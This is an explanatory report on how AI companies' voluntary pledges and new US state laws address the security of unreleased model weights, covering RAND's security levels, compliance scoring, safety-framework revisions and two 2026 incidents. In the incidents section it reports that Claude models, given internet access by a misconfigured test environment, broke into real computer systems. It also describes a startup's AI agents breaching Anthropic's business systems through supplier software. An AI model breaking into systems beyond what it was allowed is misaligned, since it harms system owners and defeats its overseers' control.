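# Voluntary commitments and legal mandates for the security of AI model weights

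## What AI companies promised about model weights, from 2023

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and adjusts its billions of numbers until the output becomes useful. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without its developer. Since July 2023, leading AI companies have promised governments that they will protect the weights of their unreleased models from theft by outsiders and by their own staff. A model is "unreleased" in this sense if the company has not published its weights. This includes models that people use every day through a website or a paid online service, because the weights stay on the company's servers.

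The promises are voluntary, so a company that breaks one faces no legal penalty for the breach itself. Legislators have since made some of them binding and are still arguing over others. Both the companies' record and the value of the new laws depend on exactly what the companies promised. Those promises are short, loosely worded and narrower than they first appear.

### What a thief gets

The US research organisation RAND (2024) explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* why the weights deserve more protection than most of a developer's other secrets. A rival who wants to build a comparable model from scratch needs the data, the algorithms and the computing power. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which might be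 possible to infer from the weights, and computers to run the model. The estimated cost of running it in 2024 was less than half a cent for about 750 words.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights or disable it, even by training a newer model. The copy works exactly as the original does, but without the filters and monitoring the developer had put around its own service. The developer may not notice the theft, because a skilled intruder can copy the file without altering it, as SecurityWeek pointed out. RAND counts one certain and one possible case of a leading model leaking beyond recall, based on press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

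Weights are easier to guard than know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes research techniques as scattered across code, documents and people's heads, so that a brief conversation can give some of them away. Weights are a single digital object, which runs to terabytes for a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time). Most staff never need to read the raw file, because they can send the model questions through an interface that returns only answers.

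Companies need different defences against theft by outsiders and theft by insiders. An outsider has to get in first, and RAND listed 38 ways of making progress towards the weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with legitimate access, is already past most of those barriers, including passwords. Companies can guard against insiders by limiting how many people can touch the weights and what any of them can do alone, and by recording what they do. The two threats can overlap, since an outsider who bribes an engineer or takes over an engineer's laptop is hard for the company's systems to distinguish from an insider. The security experts RAND consulted disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

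### RAND's five security levels

A promise of "security" means little unless it is clear which attackers it covers. RAND's report provides a scale of security levels that much of the later debate uses. RAND defines each level by the most capable attacker that a system could probably withstand, and each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system can probably withstand | Some measures RAND adds at this level |
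|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and wholly untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | An insider threat programme, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
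| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The scale covers insider threats only from SL3 up. A company could do everything RAND lists for SL2 and still lack adequate protection against a determined employee, and RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the top level, or protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that some of the missing measures might take five years to develop.

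RAND's security levels are less precise than their numbering suggests. RAND based them largely on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance for security teams and said it did not intend them as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Still, the levels make it possible to ask which attackers a company's model weights are secure against, a question the 2023 promises leave open.

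### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In the third, they promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". This commitment includes four specific undertakings.

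The companies promised to treat the weights as "core intellectual property for their business", which means guarding them as carefully as their most valuable assets. That is demanding enough for many purposes, but the protection that makes business sense may fall short of what the public would want. A company that loses its weights bears the lost revenue, but not the harm to other people if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks. A year later, RAND similarly warned against leaving security strategy entirely to a company's own team where the company's responsibility extends beyond its finances.

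The companies promised to limit access to people "whose job function requires it", a rule security engineers call least privilege. But each company decides what each job requires, and the text doesn't cap the number of people with access. A company with several hundred authorised researchers could satisfy the White House wording if it could explain why each of them needed access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that nobody can secure weights unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable.

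The companies promised to run a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats, consistent with the protections they give their most valuable trade secrets. This is the most ambitious part of the text, since an insider threat programme first appears at SL3 on RAND's scale. But the standard is again each company's existing practice, so a young company that had never seriously protected its trade secrets would have committed itself to little.

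Finally, the companies promise to keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment", both in storage and in use, to make an unsanctioned release less likely. Weights in use are harder to protect than an encrypted file in storage, because a developer has to load them into running machines to train, test or serve the model. The appropriate level of security depends on the attacker, but the text doesn't specify one.

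The commitment refers to no security standard, sets no deadline, requires no reporting on the security of weights, and gives nobody outside the company the right to check. The White House described the companies as making the commitments immediately, but the clause sets no date for the insider programme or anything else. The sixth commitment does oblige companies to publish reports, but these cover their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. An observer would struggle to prove a breach even after a theft, because the companies promised to reduce a risk, and a theft could still happen after they had reduced it.

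Some of this vagueness is understandable, because RAND had not yet published its scale in July 2023 and describing defences in detail helps attackers. The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping reports out of public view, but it does not explain why the companies offered no confidential inspection by a government or an outside auditor.

#### Which models the promise covers

The July text applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among the models that a new one would have to surpass. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out within days that this leaves out every system as capable as GPT-4 or less so. Read literally, the promise did not cover the weights of GPT-4 itself, which CNAS called the best general-purpose system of the day. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July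 2023, the promise covers nearly every later flagship model, but if it moves with the industry, a model drops out as soon as a competitor overtakes it.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). They accepted the same clause on weights, word for word, but with a different scope. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company produced at the time. The change makes sense for companies some way behind the leaders, because the July wording might not have covered any model they were likely to build. The September wording covers a company's next, more powerful model even if it trails far behind GPT-4, but not the company's existing best model.

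Neither version restrains a company that chooses to publish its weights. The commitment protects "unreleased" weights from "unsanctioned" release, and a release that the company itself decides on is sanctioned. A developer of open-weight models, which anyone may download, can therefore keep the promise by protecting the weights until it publishes them. RAND draws the same boundary because guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early commentary from a research centre on AI governance, listed open-sourcing and principles for release decisions among the notable omissions. The White House went slightly further in its September fact sheet, which recorded the companies' agreement that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered", but this still leaves the decision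 to the company.

The administration called the July commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the September round a "bridge to government action". The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify whose regulations would count. This mattered little in 2023 but became important once American states and the European Union began to legislate. GovAI thought from the outset that the promises might become either a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

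### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Ten months later the British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of promises, this time from companies in several countries. The UK government announced 16 signatories in May 2024. They were all seven of the July 2023 companies, two from the September round (Cohere and IBM), and seven that had made neither White House pledge, among them xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. In February 2025, shortly before the follow-up summit in Paris, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, bringing the total to 20.

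On model weights, the Seoul text mostly repeats the American text of July 2023. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, uses the same phrase about cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards in a list of "current best practices". It omits access by job function, the detection programme and the secure environment. Its scope is somewhat wider, because "frontier AI" now includes models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them.

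The Seoul commitments added a procedure. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explaining how it would keep risks below them. The commitments give robust security controls for unreleased weights as one example of how to do this. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no measure could keep its risks below the thresholds, and to publish any changes to its approach with the reasons for them.

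The Seoul commitments would give outsiders more to hold a company to than the word "robust" in the White House text. Each company would publish a dated document tying a level of capability to a level of protection, and any revisions would be public. But the company chooses the thresholds, and may withhold details whose publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, though it should still share them with trusted parties such as its home government. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether it follows its own framework, so it can meet this requirement without giving them any role. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

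### The Frontier Model Forum

Neither set of promises explains how a company should protect weights in practice. The industry's own guidance came from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its founding is consistent with the second White House commitment, which was to establish or join a body for developing shared standards. In July 2024 the Forum published *Foundational Security Practices*, a short brief based on its members' published material and discussions with their security staff.

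To see how the main practices fit together, suppose an engineer wants to copy an unreleased model's weights from storage to another group of machines for testing.

1. The system first checks the engineer's identity and device, using a login method that resists phishing. Sitting inside the company network is not enough.
2. Under *least privilege*, the engineer's account carries only the minimum access that the job requires. Most employees' requests would fail here.
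3. Under *quorum-based access*, a security-critical operation needs at least two privileged administrators acting together. The engineer cannot make the copy alone, and neither can any single administrator.
4. *Encryption* protects the file both in storage and on its way across the network, so that someone who steals a disk or taps the connection gets unreadable data.
5. Meanwhile *insider monitoring* logs what everyone does and flags anomalies, such as a transfer at an odd hour or to an unfamiliar machine.

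Each step covers a weakness in another. Encryption does not stop someone the company has authorised to decrypt the file, so the quorum is also needed. If two administrators collude to defeat the quorum, only monitoring remains, and it has to work fast because an alert cannot recover a copy that has already left the company's systems. RAND's higher levels address that problem with hardware that physically limits how quickly data can leave. The Forum's brief contains no such measure and names no class of attacker that its practices should withstand. It is a sensible account of ordinary good security, much of it in line with RAND's SL1 to SL3.

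The brief is not binding. The Frontier Model Forum describes its recommendations as a starting point and adds that they "may not apply to all firms in all situations". It also called the brief the first in a series and promised more detail in later ones on practices unique to frontier models. According to the Forum's *Publications*, it had issued fourteen further briefs and five technical reports by September 2026. None of them is specifically about protecting weights.

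Several publications from 2026 cover subjects close to the security of model weights. A February brief deals with adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and so acquires much of its ability without obtaining the weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) concerns people who misuse models to attack others. The Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) concerns AI systems that act on a user's behalf, and the dangers that arise when an attacker hides instructions in material they read. It also bears on weights, because it says that agents a company deploys internally can pose insider threats. If so, a rule limiting access by "job function" will eventually have to cover software as well as staff.

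The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, gave a reason for relying on the older guidance in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). He told a House subcommittee that new AI capabilities do "not demand novel security practices", and cited the 2024 brief for the controls that remain fundamental. RAND's experts stressed the foundations more than almost anything else, but RAND concluded that standard industry practice was not enough to defend against states. The Forum itself wrote in its 2024 brief that conventional measures must be combined with ones tailored to frontier AI. The tailored guidance may exist in private, but none of it is public.

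In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to privately exchange information about vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and threats, including attempts to gain unauthorised access to models. Under the terms in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for instance to improve their detection of intruders. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared information in all three categories and announced a plan to try sharing with other frontier companies. The update gave no figures, and its examples do not include an attempted theft of weights.

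A company that spots an intruder near its weights could help five competitors by warning them, since the same group may try them next. The agreement does not require companies to tell a government. The Forum treats mandatory incident reporting as separate, and argues that companies would share less if sharing voluntarily triggered a legal duty to report. That concern is reasonable, but under this arrangement the public has to learn of a theft from some other source.

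The Frontier Model Forum does not certify or audit its members' security. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists its mandates as identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing research, and facilitating information sharing. Applicants must document a track record of safety, but the report describes no inspection after they join. The Forum had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, and an executive from each of the six member companies sits on its board. Its 2024 brief suggests that independent audits can help a company demonstrate good practice even where no rule requires them, but leaves each company to decide whether to commission one.

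## How far the security promises were kept, 2024 to 2026

Neither the White House commitments nor the Frontier Model Forum provides for inspections, so outsiders assessing whether companies protect their model weights have to start from what the companies publish. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review one year after the July 2023 commitments, cited Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said the companies disclosed too little for outsiders to track compliance. Neither was commenting specifically on the security of model weights.

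### Scoring the White House commitments

Four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford ran a more systematic test. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, gathered up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

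Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four discussed each of the other 117 until they settled on a score. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and to doubt about how the commitments applied to each company.

Three of the indicators concern weights: keeping them in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Five companies earned points by disclosing something relevant.

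| Company | Secure environment for weights | Insider threat programme | Access limited to relevant staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic disclosed an insider risk programme, in its published safety policy. It did not earn the point for access because it described tools for managing access without saying that they covered weights. OpenAI earned that point by describing an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had begun. IBM and Nvidia sold relevant security services but did not clearly state that they used them on their own models.

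Some of these scoring decisions were close and not obviously consistent. Wang and colleagues gave Google a point because it limits access to necessary personnel, although their recorded reason doesn't mention weights. They refused Cohere a point for a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure, reasoning that securing infrastructure is not the same as securing weights. With only three indicators, one such decision changes a company's score by 33 percentage points.

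The paper also gives two different averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. With sixteen companies scored on three indicators, there are 48 possible points. The five companies in the table earned eight of them, or 16.7%, which supports the abstract's figure. An average of 22.9% would require 11 points. But the results section also reports that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, so the other five could have earned at most two points each, or ten in total.

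The missing three points belong to Palantir. The appendix gives Palantir full marks by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models, but the abstract counts it among the eleven companies that scored zero. Palantir's overall score is inconsistent in the same way, listed as 36.7% in one place and 47% in another, a difference of three points out of 30. The abstract of the version published in October 2025 keeps the 17% figure. Leaving Palantir out would be more sensible than either treatment, and gives eight points out of 45, or 17.8%.

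The average is still low after correcting the error, but it combines two very different groups. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum earned eight of their 18 possible points, or 44%, and the ten other signatories earned none. The 44% is more relevant to readers who care mainly about the most capable models, and it is still poor for companies that had promised all three things.

### What a low score means

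Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, which the commitment on weights did not require. They acknowledge that a company might do everything it promised and still score zero, and that it may have good security reasons for not disclosing its defences.

The score can also overstate a company's security. A company earned a point for describing a safeguard, and nobody checked whether the safeguard existed or worked. A company with careless engineers could therefore outscore one with excellent security if it documented its safeguards well and the other's lawyers were cautious about disclosure.

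Several of the scores of zero are less significant than they seem. Some signatories barely develop models of their own, so they have few weights to guard. Meta's flagship at the time was Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, and the promise stopped covering its weights once Meta published them.

The researchers answer the secrecy argument by pointing out that at least one company met each of the three indicators. If Anthropic could reveal that it had an insider risk programme, others could probably do the same without losing anything. This is persuasive for disclosing that a programme exists, because an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a company monitors for insider threats, and most attackers would assume it anyway. It is much less persuasive for disclosing the details that would let an outsider judge the programme's quality, such as which transfers trigger an alert and how quickly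 someone responds. A confidential audit would suit those details better than a web page.

Some companies had published accounts of how they met the commitments, but Wang and colleagues found that these were often very general and came without proof. They preferred a page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, though they noted that such a page shows only Anthropic's view of its own record. Because of the problems they had in scoring, they recommended to governments that future commitments define what counts as fulfilment, fit the role each company actually plays, and let the public verify the result, for instance through a report six months after signing. They wanted such reports to clarify whether companies had changed anything because of the commitments. Their own scores could not show that, since a company may have restricted access to its weights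 for commercial reasons long before it made its commitments to the White House.

### The companies' safety frameworks

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, a promise that was easier to check. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, keeps a comparison of them. The first edition, from August 2024, covered three frameworks, and the December 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve.

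Ten of those twelve frameworks come from the 16 companies that originally signed at Seoul. The other six are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. By METR's count, at least six of the original 16 missed the deadline and still had not published a framework ten months later. Of the four later signatories, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, while MiniMax and 01.ai had not.

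Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of weights, all except that of the South Korean company Naver. The eleven include frameworks from Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, companies to which Wang and colleagues gave a score of zero. Disclosure therefore improved during 2025, at least in that more companies wrote down what they intended to do. But a framework is still mostly a set of further promises, and showing that the company kept them requires other evidence.

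Companies promise different levels of protection. Google DeepMind recommends a level on RAND's scale for each of its capability thresholds, from SL2 for some kinds of misuse to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI promises "appropriate security controls" during development for models that reach the capability level it calls High, but that phrase does not specify which class of attacker the controls should stop. METR found that only eight of the twelve companies state conditions under which they would halt development.

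#### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's framework has had the most visible test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections. The security half of ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies but not the most capable states, from stealing the weights.

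A company had announced a threshold in advance, concluded that a model might have crossed it, and tightened its security without any law requiring it to, which is roughly what supporters of self-regulation hoped to see.

Eight days earlier, however, on 14 May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had taken effect. It removed "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 has to withstand. The term covers people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, and these are the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3, by comparison, is meant to withstand disgruntled employees.

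The change did not break the White House commitment, which requires a programme to detect insider threats but does not require it to stop every insider. The company also deserves some credit for admitting what its defences cannot do. But the timing is awkward, because the company revised the standard a week before it had to meet it. This showed that it could comply by weakening the standard as well as by improving its security, and outsiders can't easily tell how much it did of each.

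#### Later revisions

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy had committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a careful company that stops alone would fall behind less careful ones. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example of a safeguard affected by this reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

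The argument is stronger for expensive safeguards than for cheap ones. Defending against a leading intelligence agency is very expensive and may slow research considerably, so a company that did it alone could fall behind. And if a rival's equally capable weights are easy to steal, the thief can take those instead. But a company ought to take cheap measures, such as requiring two people to approve a copy, regardless of what its rivals do.

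*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving a personal view of the update, predicts that some readers will be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a fair reply to the charge of bad faith, but it also means the earlier commitments were weaker than many people had thought.

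OpenAI had already taken a similar position in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, where it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind had reached version 3.0 of its framework by the end of 2025. Anthropic kept revising its policy, and Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. None of this breaches the Seoul commitments, which let companies change their approach as long as they publish the changes and the reasons. A company can therefore keep those commitments while strengthening or weakening the protection it promises.

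The 2026 policy also adds regular risk reports and rules on how external reviewers are chosen and what access they get. Anthropic (2026) presented these measures as a way to increase transparency and accountability. If reviewers can examine the security of weights and publish their conclusions, they would supply much of the information that Wang and colleagues found missing. Wang and colleagues compared their work with several similar scorecards and found that all of them also lacked information about what companies do internally.

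Companies have also sometimes put safeguards ahead of a release date. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic was postponing a release to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Six weeks is a long time in this market, but Anthropic itself decided that the delay was necessary and will decide when to end it. The reported purpose was also to make the model behave more safely, rather than to protect its weights better.

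### Two security incidents in October 2026

A break-in and an arrest occurred in October 2026. Such events can reveal things about a company's security that the company would not have published.

#### Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October, the security startup Cathedral, founded a few months earlier by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents exploited third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary records, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

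Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but denied that it had reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also claimed that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's.

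Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Chowdhary reported that the test took place under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and of breaking the programme's rules (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral replied that it had followed normal research standards and minimised its access to data.

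If Anthropic's account is right, the case is mildly reassuring about weights. An intruder inside the personnel and sales software apparently could not get directly from there to the models. Keeping weights in a separate, better-guarded environment provides this protection. But an intruder who deliberately takes as little as possible is a poor test of whether the weights were out of reach. Cathedral was also a small startup, so its failure to reach them would be little evidence of how Anthropic would fare against an intelligence agency. An unnamed Trump administration official told the Washington Post that if such a young company could do this, China might not be far behind.

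The stolen salary records and internal messages could help a spy seeking the weights work out which engineers have access, which of them might be unhappy, and how to write them a convincing message. The White House commitment covers the weights but not this kind of information.

Suppliers are a weak point for the whole industry. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called the connection of outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). Earlier that year, a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment gave Claude models internet access, and they broke into real computer systems during tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to a failure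 of its operational security. The incidents did not put model weights at risk, but a company that can misjudge whether a test environment is connected to the internet could make the same mistake about a machine that holds weights.

#### The recording device at OpenAI

The other case concerned an alleged insider. On 30 September OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room at its San Francisco offices, and on 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). According to the criminal complaint, described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. Prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting, or trying to intercept,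 oral communications.

OpenAI traced the recorder to the engineer with the help of its own models, then added a camera to the room. According to the complaint, the camera filmed the engineer entering and checking behind the television. OpenAI fired the engineer and announced that it had "no indications" that this person had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

The allegations are consistent with a spy seeking know-how that people reveal in conversation, which access controls on weights do not protect. So even if the bugging were proven, it would not show that OpenAI had broken its promise about weights.

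The case offers a little more evidence of how OpenAI detects insider threats. Within days of obtaining the recorder, OpenAI identified a suspect and called in the FBI. Before that, existing cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, although the engineer had no authority to enter it. The complaint also describes repeated searches for information about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. A good insider threat programme might have connected these signs earlier, but they are easier to recognise in hindsight, since many innocent employees walk past meeting rooms and look up information about them.

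Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements about their weights are self-reported, and OpenAI qualified its statement with "at this time" while the FBI was still investigating. The public learned of the intrusion at Anthropic because Cathedral wanted to publicise it, and of the recorder at OpenAI after prosecutors filed a court complaint. A thief who copied weights would have no reason to announce it, so the public might not learn of such a theft.

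## Security duties become law, 2023 to 2026

A law on the security of model weights can impose one of three kinds of duty. A *publish-and-follow* duty requires a company to write, publish and follow a security plan. A *general standard* requires "adequate" or "reasonable" protection and leaves a regulator or court to judge whether a company has provided it. A duty of *inspected controls* requires a company to install specific measures, such as an isolated network or two-person approval for copying weights, and gives someone the power to check them.

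The main difference is who decides how much security is enough. Under publish-and-follow, the company decides. Under a general standard, the regulator makes the final decision, though perhaps only after a theft. With inspected controls, lawmakers or their experts decide in advance, so a company knows what is required, but the list may soon be out of date. California, New York and Illinois have enacted publish-and-follow duties and the European Union has enacted a general standard, but none of them has made a list of inspected controls compulsory.

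### Federal orders and a vetoed bill

In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies training the most powerful models to tell the federal government who held the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them, but it set no minimum level of protection. These reports would have given officials some of the information that outsiders lack about the voluntary commitments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

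California's legislature tried to impose stronger duties in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have had to protect those models against unauthorised access and be able to shut them down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", one of the bill's most controversial provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

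In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that restricted sending the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad and attached security conditions to them. This was the closest the federal government had come to specifying security controls for weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

The federal government returned to export controls a year later. On 12 June 2026 it issued a directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, CSIS reports. Export controls restrict who a company may knowingly give access or a copy to, but they do not by themselves set a standard of protection. A company could obey such a directive and still keep the weights on a poorly guarded server. The directive might reduce the insider threat slightly if it also kept some staff away from the weights. But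 it would sort staff by citizenship rather than by job, as the 2023 pledge had done, so it would not address the threat from a disgruntled administrator who is a US citizen.

### California, New York and Illinois

CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. Security measures mostly survived, appearing in eight of the nine texts compared. The exception is Anthropic's own proposal for legislation, and CSIS found that omission surprising.

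California's SB 53 came first. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Lawmakers found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The act covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework.

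Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". This wording covers insiders but doesn't specify which ones, so a company has addressed internal parties whether it plans only for careless employees or for a spy with administrator rights.

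The company may redact the published framework to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Allowing redactions is a reasonable answer to the worry that publishing defences helps attackers, but the act doesn't assign anyone to read the full version routinely.

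New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily revised final version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause on weights as California's law, but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. That wording could give the state grounds to object if a company promises only "appropriate" security in its framework.

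The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to implement it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The office can write implementing rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks. These powers probably do not let the office set a minimum level of security, since the act contains none.

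An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill came closer to a general standard. It would have required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" and describe reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors". Developers would also have faced a yearly independent audit and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The audit requirement met fierce opposition, according to CSIS, and legislators removed it.

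In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the law requires companies to adopt safeguards against the theft of weights from that date. The Act's text is weaker. It repeats California's duty to publish a framework and follow it, and this duty starts only on 1 January 2028. Incident reporting and registration with the state begin in 2027.

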